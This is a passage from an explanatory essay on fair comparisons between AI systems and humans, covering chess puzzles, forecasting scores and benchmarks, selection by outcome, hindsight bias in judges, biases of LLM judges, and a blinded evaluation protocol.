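| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |
| AlphaZero, with search | 95.6% | 2470 |
| DeepMind's largest network, no search | 95.4% | 2299 |
| DeepMind's smallest network, no search | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Leela's move-choosing network, no search | 88.6% | 2292 |

The last two programs solved almost the same share of puzzles, but the Leela network's expected score in a match against the other was about 82%. It was about as strong as DeepMind's largest network, which solved many more puzzles. One possible reason is that DeepMind's networks learned from positions in human games on Lichess, where the puzzles also come from, while Leela's learned by playing against itself.

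Stockfish's perfect score is partly circular, because Stockfish also supplied the answers. If it misjudged a position when Lichess made the puzzle, a program that repeated the mistake would get a point and one that found a better move would not. The two versions of Stockfish also score almost the same on the puzzles, though their ratings differ by 224 Elo points.

Language models show a similar gap between puzzles and games. At the end of 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated the best model tested at only 758 Elo, about the level of an average online player. Most of the models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested in October 2026 were much stronger, even allowing for a different rating scale. Each model played 32 games against engines and was given 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with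 Stockfish's best move.

| Model | Elo | Puzzles: whole line without a mistake | Puzzles: first move not a mistake | Ordinary positions: first move not a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 68.8% | 91.6% | 97.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 66.9% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 65.1% | 81.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 35.6% | 53.5% | 73.6% |
| C1-4B | 514 | – | 43.2% | 38.8% |

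QUEEN scores only 2 percentage points higher than Gemini on whole puzzle lines. In games it is rated almost 500 Elo points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 95% against Gemini. With 32 games per model, each rating could easily be off by 100 points, but errors of that size are far too small to explain the difference.

The mistake rates in ordinary positions help explain this. QUEEN made a mistake in 2.9% of them and Gemini in 11%. If mistakes occurred independently at these rates, QUEEN would play 40 moves without a mistake in about 31% of games and Gemini in about 1%. A less reliable player has dozens of chances to spoil a good position in a game, but only a few in a puzzle.

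C1-4B, a small language model trained on chess puzzles, avoided a mistake on the first move of 43% of the puzzles and lost all 32 games. It was the only model that did worse on ordinary positions than on puzzles. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) reports that a tiny network trained only on puzzles, with 13 million positions, solved about 72% of a set of checkmate puzzles and beat larger chess-trained language models. The same design trained only on positions from games between versions of Stockfish solved 2%, but it had seen only about 55,000 positions, so the contrast reflects the amount of training as well as its kind. Tang concludes that a puzzle score by itself is a poor measure of how well a language model understands chess, which fits the results of Bhaskar's team.

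### Positions that engines misplay

Chess enthusiasts also compose or collect positions because engines get them wrong. A common type is the fortress, in which one side is far behind in material but the other side can't break through. An engine that finds no way through may still evaluate the position as winning because the attacker has an extra rook.

These collections select for AI failure, much as adversarial filtering does for language models. Suppose someone gathers 100 positions that an engine misplays, and a club player solves 60 of them. The engine scores zero because of how the positions were chosen, but it would still easily beat the club player in a match. If such a position came up once in 2,000 moves, an engine that makes 40 moves per game would meet one every 50 games. Even if it lost half a point each time, its average score would fall by only one percentage point. Often it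 would lose nothing, because an engine that overestimates its chances against a fortress may move its pieces back and forth until the game is drawn.

Researchers sometimes use such positions to show what a new engine can do. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) includes a fortress in which its network finds the only move that draws, and another position in which it traps a rook. These examples show that the network can handle such patterns but not how often it does, because they are a few chosen successes.

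A weakness matters much more if it affects common positions. The DeepMind networks rated all overwhelmingly winning moves about equally and had no memory of their previous moves, so they sometimes switched between plans instead of finishing the game. In one position, the smallest network chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. A collection of such choices would make a strong player look like a beginner, but it would also reveal a real problem, because most won games include a winning position. Ruoss and colleagues addressed the problem by having Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five appeared to have a better than 99% chance of winning.

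The largest network's rating on Lichess was 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to throw away the win.

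## Forecasting, where the outcome settles the score

Researchers need a strong engine to score chess moves, but they can score forecasts by waiting for the outcome. If one forecaster gives a hurricane a 30% chance of reaching Florida and another gives it 60%, researchers can score both against what happens, without a judge to decide who chose better. The forecasts don't affect whether the hurricane arrives, so the records aren't missing any outcomes, whereas lending records can't show whether loans that nobody made would have been repaid. But researchers can still ruin the comparison through the questions they pick, even when no forecaster has made a mistake.

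### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

This score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. The score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

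The last term is the same whatever they report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

The win rate isn't proper. Suppose that 100 events each have an 80% chance of happening, and 80 of them do. A crowd that answers 80% every time has an average Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). Someone who answers 100% every time beats the crowd on the 80 events that happen, for a win rate of 80%, but has a worse average of 0.20 because each of the 20 misses adds a full point to their total. For probabilities, then, researchers should compare average scores instead of counting wins.

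### Questions that the crowd "got wrong"

Suppose that a rival gives the same 100 events a 60% chance:

| Events | Crowd (80%) | Rival (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 that happened | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The 20 that didn't | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| All 100 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A researcher who collects the crowd's failures will keep only the 20 events that didn't happen, and the rival will look much better on those. But the crowd made no mistake, since one in five events with an 80% chance should fail to happen.

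Collecting such questions favors any forecaster who is less confident than the crowd. A program that answers 50% to everything would beat the crowd on every question where the crowd gave the wrong outcome more than a 50% chance. It could do this without any information about the questions, whereas the AI in the hospital's test had to find the right diagnosis to win a file.

A second-human control corrects for one doctor's bad luck, but it doesn't help here because the 20 failed events were bad luck for every well-informed forecaster. An equally good second crowd would also answer 80% and score 0.64, so the rival would seem to beat both crowds.

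### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake that came without a public warning killed 309 people in L'Aquila. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), if the public looks at forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasting one every time becomes a good strategy, and honest forecasters lose their reputations.

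They demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. A third of the variance in the outcomes is predictable and the rest is noise. One forecaster knows the predictable part exactly, which is the best anyone can do. Another always forecasts the long-run average of zero. An "extremist" takes the best possible forecast and adds 2.5 to it, a deliberate and very large error. Their average squared errors were as follows:

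| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall and the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, mostly because of high noise that nobody could have foreseen. The best possible forecasts for them average only about 0.7, while the extremist's average about 3.2, which happens to be closer to the outcomes. When most of the variation is predictable, the best forecaster does best even on the extremes. So the dilemma is worst for earthquakes, financial crises and other things that people can hardly predict.

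Shops have a small version of the same problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of evaluating a demand forecast after strawberries sell out by midday. Even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low if it is judged only on such days, and too high if it is judged only on days with unsold strawberries.

Keeping all the cases but giving extreme outcomes more weight doesn't fix the problem, because any weight that depends on the outcome makes a proper score improper. Forecasters then do best by shifting probability towards the outcomes that count most, so if only floods count, they should forecast a flood with certainty.

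Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that put the weight somewhere else. Suppose a forecaster gives a full probability distribution for tomorrow's rainfall. It implies a probability that the total will be at most 10 mm, another for 20 mm, and so on, and each of these has its own Brier score. The threshold-weighted score adds them up:

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that rainfall will be at most z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual rainfall y was at most z, and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) can be set to zero below 50 mm, so that only the forecast of heavy rain matters. But the score covers every day, including dry ones, so a forecaster who predicts a flood every morning gets a worse score for each false alarm. In the simulation, with all the weight on the extreme range, the best possible forecaster scored 0.018, one who always gave the average scored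 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575.

The weighted score restores the correct ranking of the forecasters, though the gap between the top two is tiny. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was superior. A researcher may therefore lose little by scoring every case in the ordinary way.

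### Picking questions before anyone knows the answer

Selecting questions by the forecast is much safer than selecting them by the outcome. If a researcher takes every question on which a calibrated crowd answered 80%, the sample includes the 20% of cases in which the event didn't happen.

The same goes for questions where an AI disagrees with a prediction market, in which people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Suppose a researcher collects every question with a market price of 80% and an AI forecast of 60%. The AI has the better average score if fewer than 70% of the events happen, and the market does if more do. Either result is possible, so the test is fair. As with the laboratory tests, the two scores differ only on the questions where the forecasts disagree, so an advantage of 0.03 on a tenth of all questions is an advantage of 0.003 overall.

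Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used this kind of selection with a system built on GPT-4-era models, which are now long out of date. The system searched for news and forecast each of 914 test questions at up to five dates. They compared its forecasts with the combined forecasts of people on five forecasting platforms.

| Forecasts included | AI system | Crowd | Share of forecasts |
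|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 100% |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 51% |
| Crowd between 30% and 70%, early date, at least five relevant articles | 0.240 | 0.247 | 22% |

The crowd was clearly better overall, but the system was slightly ahead in the last row. This selection is legitimate because forecasters know all three conditions when they make the forecast. A user could have applied the rule immediately, consulting the system on uncertain new questions with plenty of news coverage and the crowd on everything else.

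The last row doesn't show that the system forecast better than people. Halawi's team chose questions on which the crowd was unsure, which removed those on which the crowd knew most. On the excluded forecasts, where the crowd was confident, the figures imply a score of roughly 0.05 for the crowd and 0.12 for the system. It's also easy to match the crowd when its forecasts are near 50%, since always answering 50% scores 0.25 and the crowd scored 0.247. The system's lead of 0.007 isn't much larger than the standard errors of the two scores (0.005 and 0.004), which Halawi and colleagues think are probably too small. Perhaps more usefully, averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave a better Brier score than either alone, both overall and under every condition the team tried, so the system's forecasts evidently contained information that the crowd's lacked, even where they were less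 accurate.

Researchers also have to fix a rule of this kind before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, they could try twenty conditions and report the one where the AI did best, which would be selecting by outcome.

### Tests on past questions

Waiting for outcomes can take months, so researchers often test a model on events whose outcomes are already known, while trying to restrict it to what people knew at an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways this backtesting goes wrong.

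One of them is a hidden form of selection by outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died. A model with access to the date of the test can work out the answer without forecasting. The reverse happens with questions such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, which can be settled early only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another dataset. They propose including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

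Answers also leak through search engines. When Paleka's team searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, they got results about American politics, although the date meant little in politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Even an old page can hint at the outcome if the search engine ranks it highly because of what happened later. Models' training cutoffs are unreliable too. GPT-4o normally answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, but it described the meeting, with the correct date, when the prompt said that its knowledge ran to that month. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

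Writing questions from old news articles creates a different problem, because newspapers report what happened far more than what didn't. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought of the question without knowing the answer. Paleka's team estimates that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are similarly over-specific, though they admit this is a subjective judgment.

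The mix of questions affects the comparison even without leakage. Suppose half the events in a test have a 50% chance of happening and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% events perfectly but has no insight into the others scores 0.125. One who has no special insight into the 5% events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% events scores about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. A company worried about rare disasters might still prefer the first forecaster.

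Another weakness of contests is that many questions can depend on the same event. In September 2024, a forecaster could treat one result of the American presidential election as certain and answer every question about 2025 accordingly. This is a poor way to forecast, but it improves the chance of finishing first because the forecaster has about an even chance of being right on all the questions that depend on the election. The winner of a contest about 2022 admitted trying to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. When many AI systems enter a contest, the top system's rank probably reflects luck as well as skill.

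Paleka's team don't show that any of these flaws actually produced a false claim. They show that the published tests couldn't rule it out.

### ForecastBench and its two-year-old human scores

The surest way to prevent leaks is to ask about the future. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test with only questions that were still open when the forecasts came in. Its human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and they beat the language models of the time. They were still ahead in October 2025, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

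That changed in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program generates the other half from databases, such as those on share prices or armed conflicts. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

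The superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered newer questions since then. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A forecaster who does as well as the market gets zero, and one who does better gets a negative score.

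In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated these scores in August. On the 57 settled market questions from 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's best entry had an adjusted score of −0.0220, with a confidence interval from about −0.040 to −0.006. The difference between Cassi and the superforecasters is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so it is fair to describe them as level but not to say that either won. One side could still be noticeably better, with too little data to show it.

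The adjustment can be unfair because it is easier to beat the market on some questions than on others. Dominus found that forecasters do best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, and Halawi's system showed the same pattern against the crowd. A set with many such questions would improve the adjusted score of whoever answered it. In this case the effect was negligible. Giving the superforecasters the same mix of questions as the AI systems changed their score by only 0.0006.

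A bigger worry is that forecasters can copy the market, since people and AI systems both see a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The institute ran its own simple models with and without this price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the market. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored slightly higher, about 70.9.

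The stronger entries may do more than copy, but few have shown it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none beat it convincingly once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This standard is demanding because the due-date price reflects ten more days of news than the price the entrants saw. Comparing forecasters with the market is still the right idea, and Paleka's team had also proposed it, since matching a crowd proves little when its forecast is available to copy.

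Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, when they normally discuss questions in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the complaint is reasonable. It resembles the one about Microsoft's diagnosis study, where the physicians couldn't consult anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published the results by early December.

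### Same questions, same week

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids most of these problems. Each season it gives AI systems, which it calls bots, hundreds of new questions, and gives some of the same questions to ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, it drew the shared questions largely at random from each week's list, and 99 of them counted toward the comparison. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, so both sides had much the same news. Neither side saw the other's forecasts.

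Metaculus compares the median or average forecast of the professionals with that of the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their results on questions the professionals weren't given, so a bot can't be selected because of good luck on the shared questions.

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened, divided by the professionals' probability for it. At zero the teams are level. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average for each season with a professional comparison:

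| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave a 41% probability to outcomes the professionals put at 50%. At −0.26, the bots gave 49.9%. The summer gap (p = 0.935) and the improvement since spring are both far too small to distinguish from chance. The spring score had a confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4, so a modest lead for either side remains possible.

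This is the best evidence that teams of leading AI systems and teams of expert forecasters were about level in 2026. The professionals also use language models in their work, so it doesn't show how people would do without AI. Individually, the best people were still ahead of the bots, since four of the ten professionals beat every one of them in the summer.

A win rate would have been misleading here. In spring the professionals scored better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages were close.

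Metaculus also runs a Cup, open to any human or AI, in which all entrants forecast the same questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in late August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. A year earlier, he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people. He works with one of the companies whose system does well in the Cup. Top places in a large contest also depend on luck and bold guesses, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two teams.

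Stories about betting profits are even harder to interpret. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, no betting strategy gives a trader more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. Luck would be a poor explanation if this trader had been picked at random, but successful traders tell their stories at conferences and the others mostly don't. This is selection by outcome again, applied to forecasters instead of questions. A complete record of the AI's bets and of other AI traders' results would be much more informative.

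By November, Alexander (2026) considered it settled in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and wanted to know how far this extends to other kinds. One such kind is the conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. If they lose, the forecast can never be scored, because there will be no outcome to compare it with.

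## What judges know and how it changes their verdicts

Many ordinary decisions, like some conditional forecasts, can't be compared by waiting for the outcome. If a doctor prescribed one drug and the AI suggests another, only the doctor's choice has a result. Someone has to judge which choice was better, and the verdict can depend on what else that person knows.

Researchers can hide three facts from a judge:

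- Who made each choice. A judge who knows may favour the AI or mark it down.
- How the case ended. A judge who knows that the patient died may think worse of the treatment.
- Why the case is in the study. A judge who knows that every file comes from a register of missed diagnoses will look for a mistake, and will probably find one.

Judges who don't know whether a choice came from a person or an AI may still know how the case turned out. In the Boston emergency study, the graders mostly couldn't tell which lists came from the AI, but they had read how each case ended.

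### How the ending changes a verdict

The classic experiments on hindsight bias are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a short passage, for example about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and most of them were given a false one. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the passages, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

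Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. Students who tried to answer as if they didn't know it still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students did. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from early defeats than did students who read that the Gurkhas had won.

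The size of this effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replication studies, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants, and one of the failures was a preregistered study from 2025.

Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias in that the judge grades a decision by its result even when they know how likely that result was. Suppose a doctor sends home a patient with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a blood clot, and the patient turns out to have one. A judge with hindsight bias thinks the risk must have looked more like one in twenty. A judge with outcome bias accepts that the risk was one in a thousand but still marks the doctor down because the patient had a clot.

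Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated this second error by giving people the odds. In one of their cases, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated such decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people for *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the effect again.

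People may even prefer a lucky decision-maker to a sensible one. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a fictional partner bets on drawing a red card from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switches to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a loss, because a loss suggests that the first deck has few red cards, but it doesn't make sense after a win. Yet when the partner won, 13 participants became more willing to let the partner decide for them and 1 became less willing. When the partner lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

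Even experts judging work in their own field can be influenced by how a case turned out. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care "appropriate" by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The reviewers didn't know the purpose of the study.

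More recent experiments show the same bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee GPs in the Netherlands scored written cases out of 10. The same reasoning scored 6.26 on average when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. *Using case vignettes* reports a similar test with 191 doctors. A bad outcome lowered the ratings they gave in three of four cases, but not in the fourth, where the care was excellent. Judges may therefore be least biased when a decision is clearly good, but the closest comparisons between an AI and a person probably involve less obvious decisions.

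### A failed choice against an untried one

These biases favour the AI when researchers pick cases in which the human's choice failed. The judge knows about that failure, but nobody tried the AI's proposal, so the judge can't see what problems it might have had in practice, such as a patient refusing the drug in a treatment plan.

When people know how the rejected option would have turned out, they take it into account. Baron and Hershey described a man who takes a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. In most real cases, the judge never learns whether the AI's proposal would have worked and can easily imagine that it would have.

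This bias adds to selection on human error. If researchers keep only the half of the human decisions that look worse on a signal with a correlation of 0.5, an equally good AI wins 61.5% of the cases. If the judge also marks each human choice down by half a standard deviation because it failed, the AI wins about 75%.

A second-human control also reveals this effect. The new person's proposals are untried too, so the judge will favour them over the failed originals, and the AI has to beat the new person's win rate. Some of the bias remains if people repeat each other's choices more often than the AI does, because a proposal that repeats the failed choice gets the same bad mark.

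### When the judge should know the ending

Hiding the outcome of a case from judges can make their verdicts less accurate. For example, a judge who doesn't know what was wrong with a patient may make the same mistake as the doctor, and then mark down an AI that got it right. This risk is greater in a collection of human mistakes, because some of those cases mislead most people.

Knowing the outcome is most useful for judging a decision when the correct answer already existed at the time. A tumour was either there on the day of the scan or it wasn't, and a later biopsy may show which. The outcome is least useful when it depended on chance after the decision. The result of the heart operation was still undetermined when the physician chose it, so one patient's death is weak evidence against that choice.

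A bad outcome can be weak evidence that a decision was unsound. Suppose half of all decisions are sound, and sound ones end badly 8% of the time. If unsound ones end badly 12% of the time, a bad outcome raises the chance that the decision was unsound from 50% to only 60%. If unsound ones end badly 72% of the time, the chance rises to 90%.

The completeness of the record also matters. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. A patient's death, for example, may suggest that the doctor ignored a warning sign that nobody wrote down. If the judge has all the same information, the judge can't learn anything more about the quality of the decision from the outcome.

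PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises against revealing a patient's outcome to people who classify diagnostic mistakes. For a comparison with AI, it seems right to hide the severity of harm, which swayed the anaesthesiologists, but too strict to hide the diagnosis. A judge can learn that the patient had a clot without learning whether she died. But if the question is whether it was reasonable to send her home, the judge shouldn't know about the clot either.

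Anthropic's research detours raise both kinds of question. The rest of a session may reveal why a training run was crashing. Whether it made sense to check the hardware first depends on how common hardware faults are, and one session provides little evidence of that. The Claude judge could see how the session ended when it assessed both.

### AI judges and hindsight

Language models are far cheaper than expert reviewers, but they too can read too much into chance outcomes. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 recent models the record of two tools, one clearly more reliable over hundreds of runs, and a report of one run in which the better tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full record, and chose a tool. The new sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with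 0.4% when they read a lesson from a successful run. Six models showed a clear effect, while the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed little or none. Nakayashiki also cites an earlier experiment on legal responsibility in which hindsight affected language models much more than people.

Instructions to ignore a fact may backfire. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this with race and gender in decisions such as loan approvals. It measured how far GPT-4.1's answers were from those it gave when the prompt left out race and gender. The average distance, in log-odds of answering "yes", was 3.85 with no instruction, 4.64 when the model was told to ignore the information, and 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing it. With an AI judge, unlike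 a person who already knows the ending, researchers can start a new session that leaves the ending out.

Telling a judge why a case was chosen can also bias its verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But one had also received a false warning from an earlier screening, and it failed the run. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that an earlier score can similarly sway an AI judge, and that neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect where the researchers tried them. A second judge therefore shouldn't see the first one's verdict.

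### Whose text, how long and in which order

Many AI judges prefer text by their own or related models. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, with human annotators. In nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers by an extra 5 to 11 percentage points.

Some models favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, but chose a given answer by another model both times in only 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% and another model's in 42%. Eight models favoured themselves,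 nine did the reverse and three were close to neutral. We therefore can't assume either that a Claude judge favours Claude or that it doesn't.

Some of the apparent favouritism may also be ordinary error. A judge that gets a maths problem wrong may accept the same wrong answer from anyone, including itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for a baseline on one set of maths problems, which lowers the measured self-preference of five models from a range of 16 to 47 percentage points to a range of −7 to 19.

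*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" on pieces of creative writing shifted verdicts towards the text labelled human by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for a Gemini model. A visible label could therefore count against the AI even when the judge likes its style. The judge's explanations won't reveal this, because the models in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) almost never mentioned such labels in theirs.

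Both human and AI judges tend to favor longer answers, AI judges more so. In the comparison by Mikhailov and colleagues, AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. For overall quality, the gap grew to 9 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and disappeared when the lengths were similar. In a test of spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a length bias of 17.3% in AI judges and 12.9% in human judges. A model that writes three paragraphs will therefore have an advantage over a researcher who wrote one line.

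The order of the answers can matter more than either. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, only 64.8% of verdicts on average stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. The rate was 87% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts. Most of Mikhailov's judges leaned towards the first answer, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral.

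### How well the remedies work

Showing each pair in both orders stops position from favouring either side, but it leaves many pairs undecided. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the AI wins 40 in both orders, loses 25 in both, and wins the other 35 in only one order. Its win rate could then be anything from 40% to 75%, depending on how the researchers count those 35 pairs.

Rewriting answers to hide who wrote them has mixed results. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own text less often and were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. But when the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style, self-preference rose. With no difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. *Beyond the Surface*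 (2025) likewise finds that both writing style and a judge's training influence the bias. A judge that shares the tested model's beliefs will therefore still tend to agree with it after rewriting.

Yang and colleagues asked the judge to compare two answers on accuracy, depth and three other qualities, then took the majority result. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, leaving more than two-thirds of it.

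Adding AI judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to disagree with human annotators on the same comparisons. When one of Mikhailov's five best judges disagreed with the human annotator, another of the five also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge. Judges from different model families agreed with each other almost as much as judges from the same family, so choosing models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent verdicts.

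### A workable protocol

Researchers can combine the more successful remedies as follows:

1. Freeze the record at the moment of the decision. Remove later entries, and also file names or dates that hint at the ending.
2. Give this record to the AI and to a new person, and collect a choice from each.
3. Rewrite both choices, and the original one, in the same format and at a similar length. The rewriter shouldn't be the judge or the tested AI, and someone should check that the meaning survived.
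4. Mix in cases in which the original decision was good, so that the judges can't assume a mistake.
5. Have two judges compare the choices independently, without the source, the ending or each other's verdicts. An AI judge should see each pair in both orders, in separate sessions.
6. After each verdict, ask the judges to guess which choice came from the AI, with "can't tell" as an option.
7. Report the guesses, the ties and the judges' agreement before any discussion.

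A judge can often guess which choice is the AI's without recognising its style. If the AI's choice is better in 70% of pairs, and the judge assumes that the better choice must be the AI's, the judge could guess correctly 70% of the time. It is better to check whether the AI still does well in pairs where the judge answered "can't tell".

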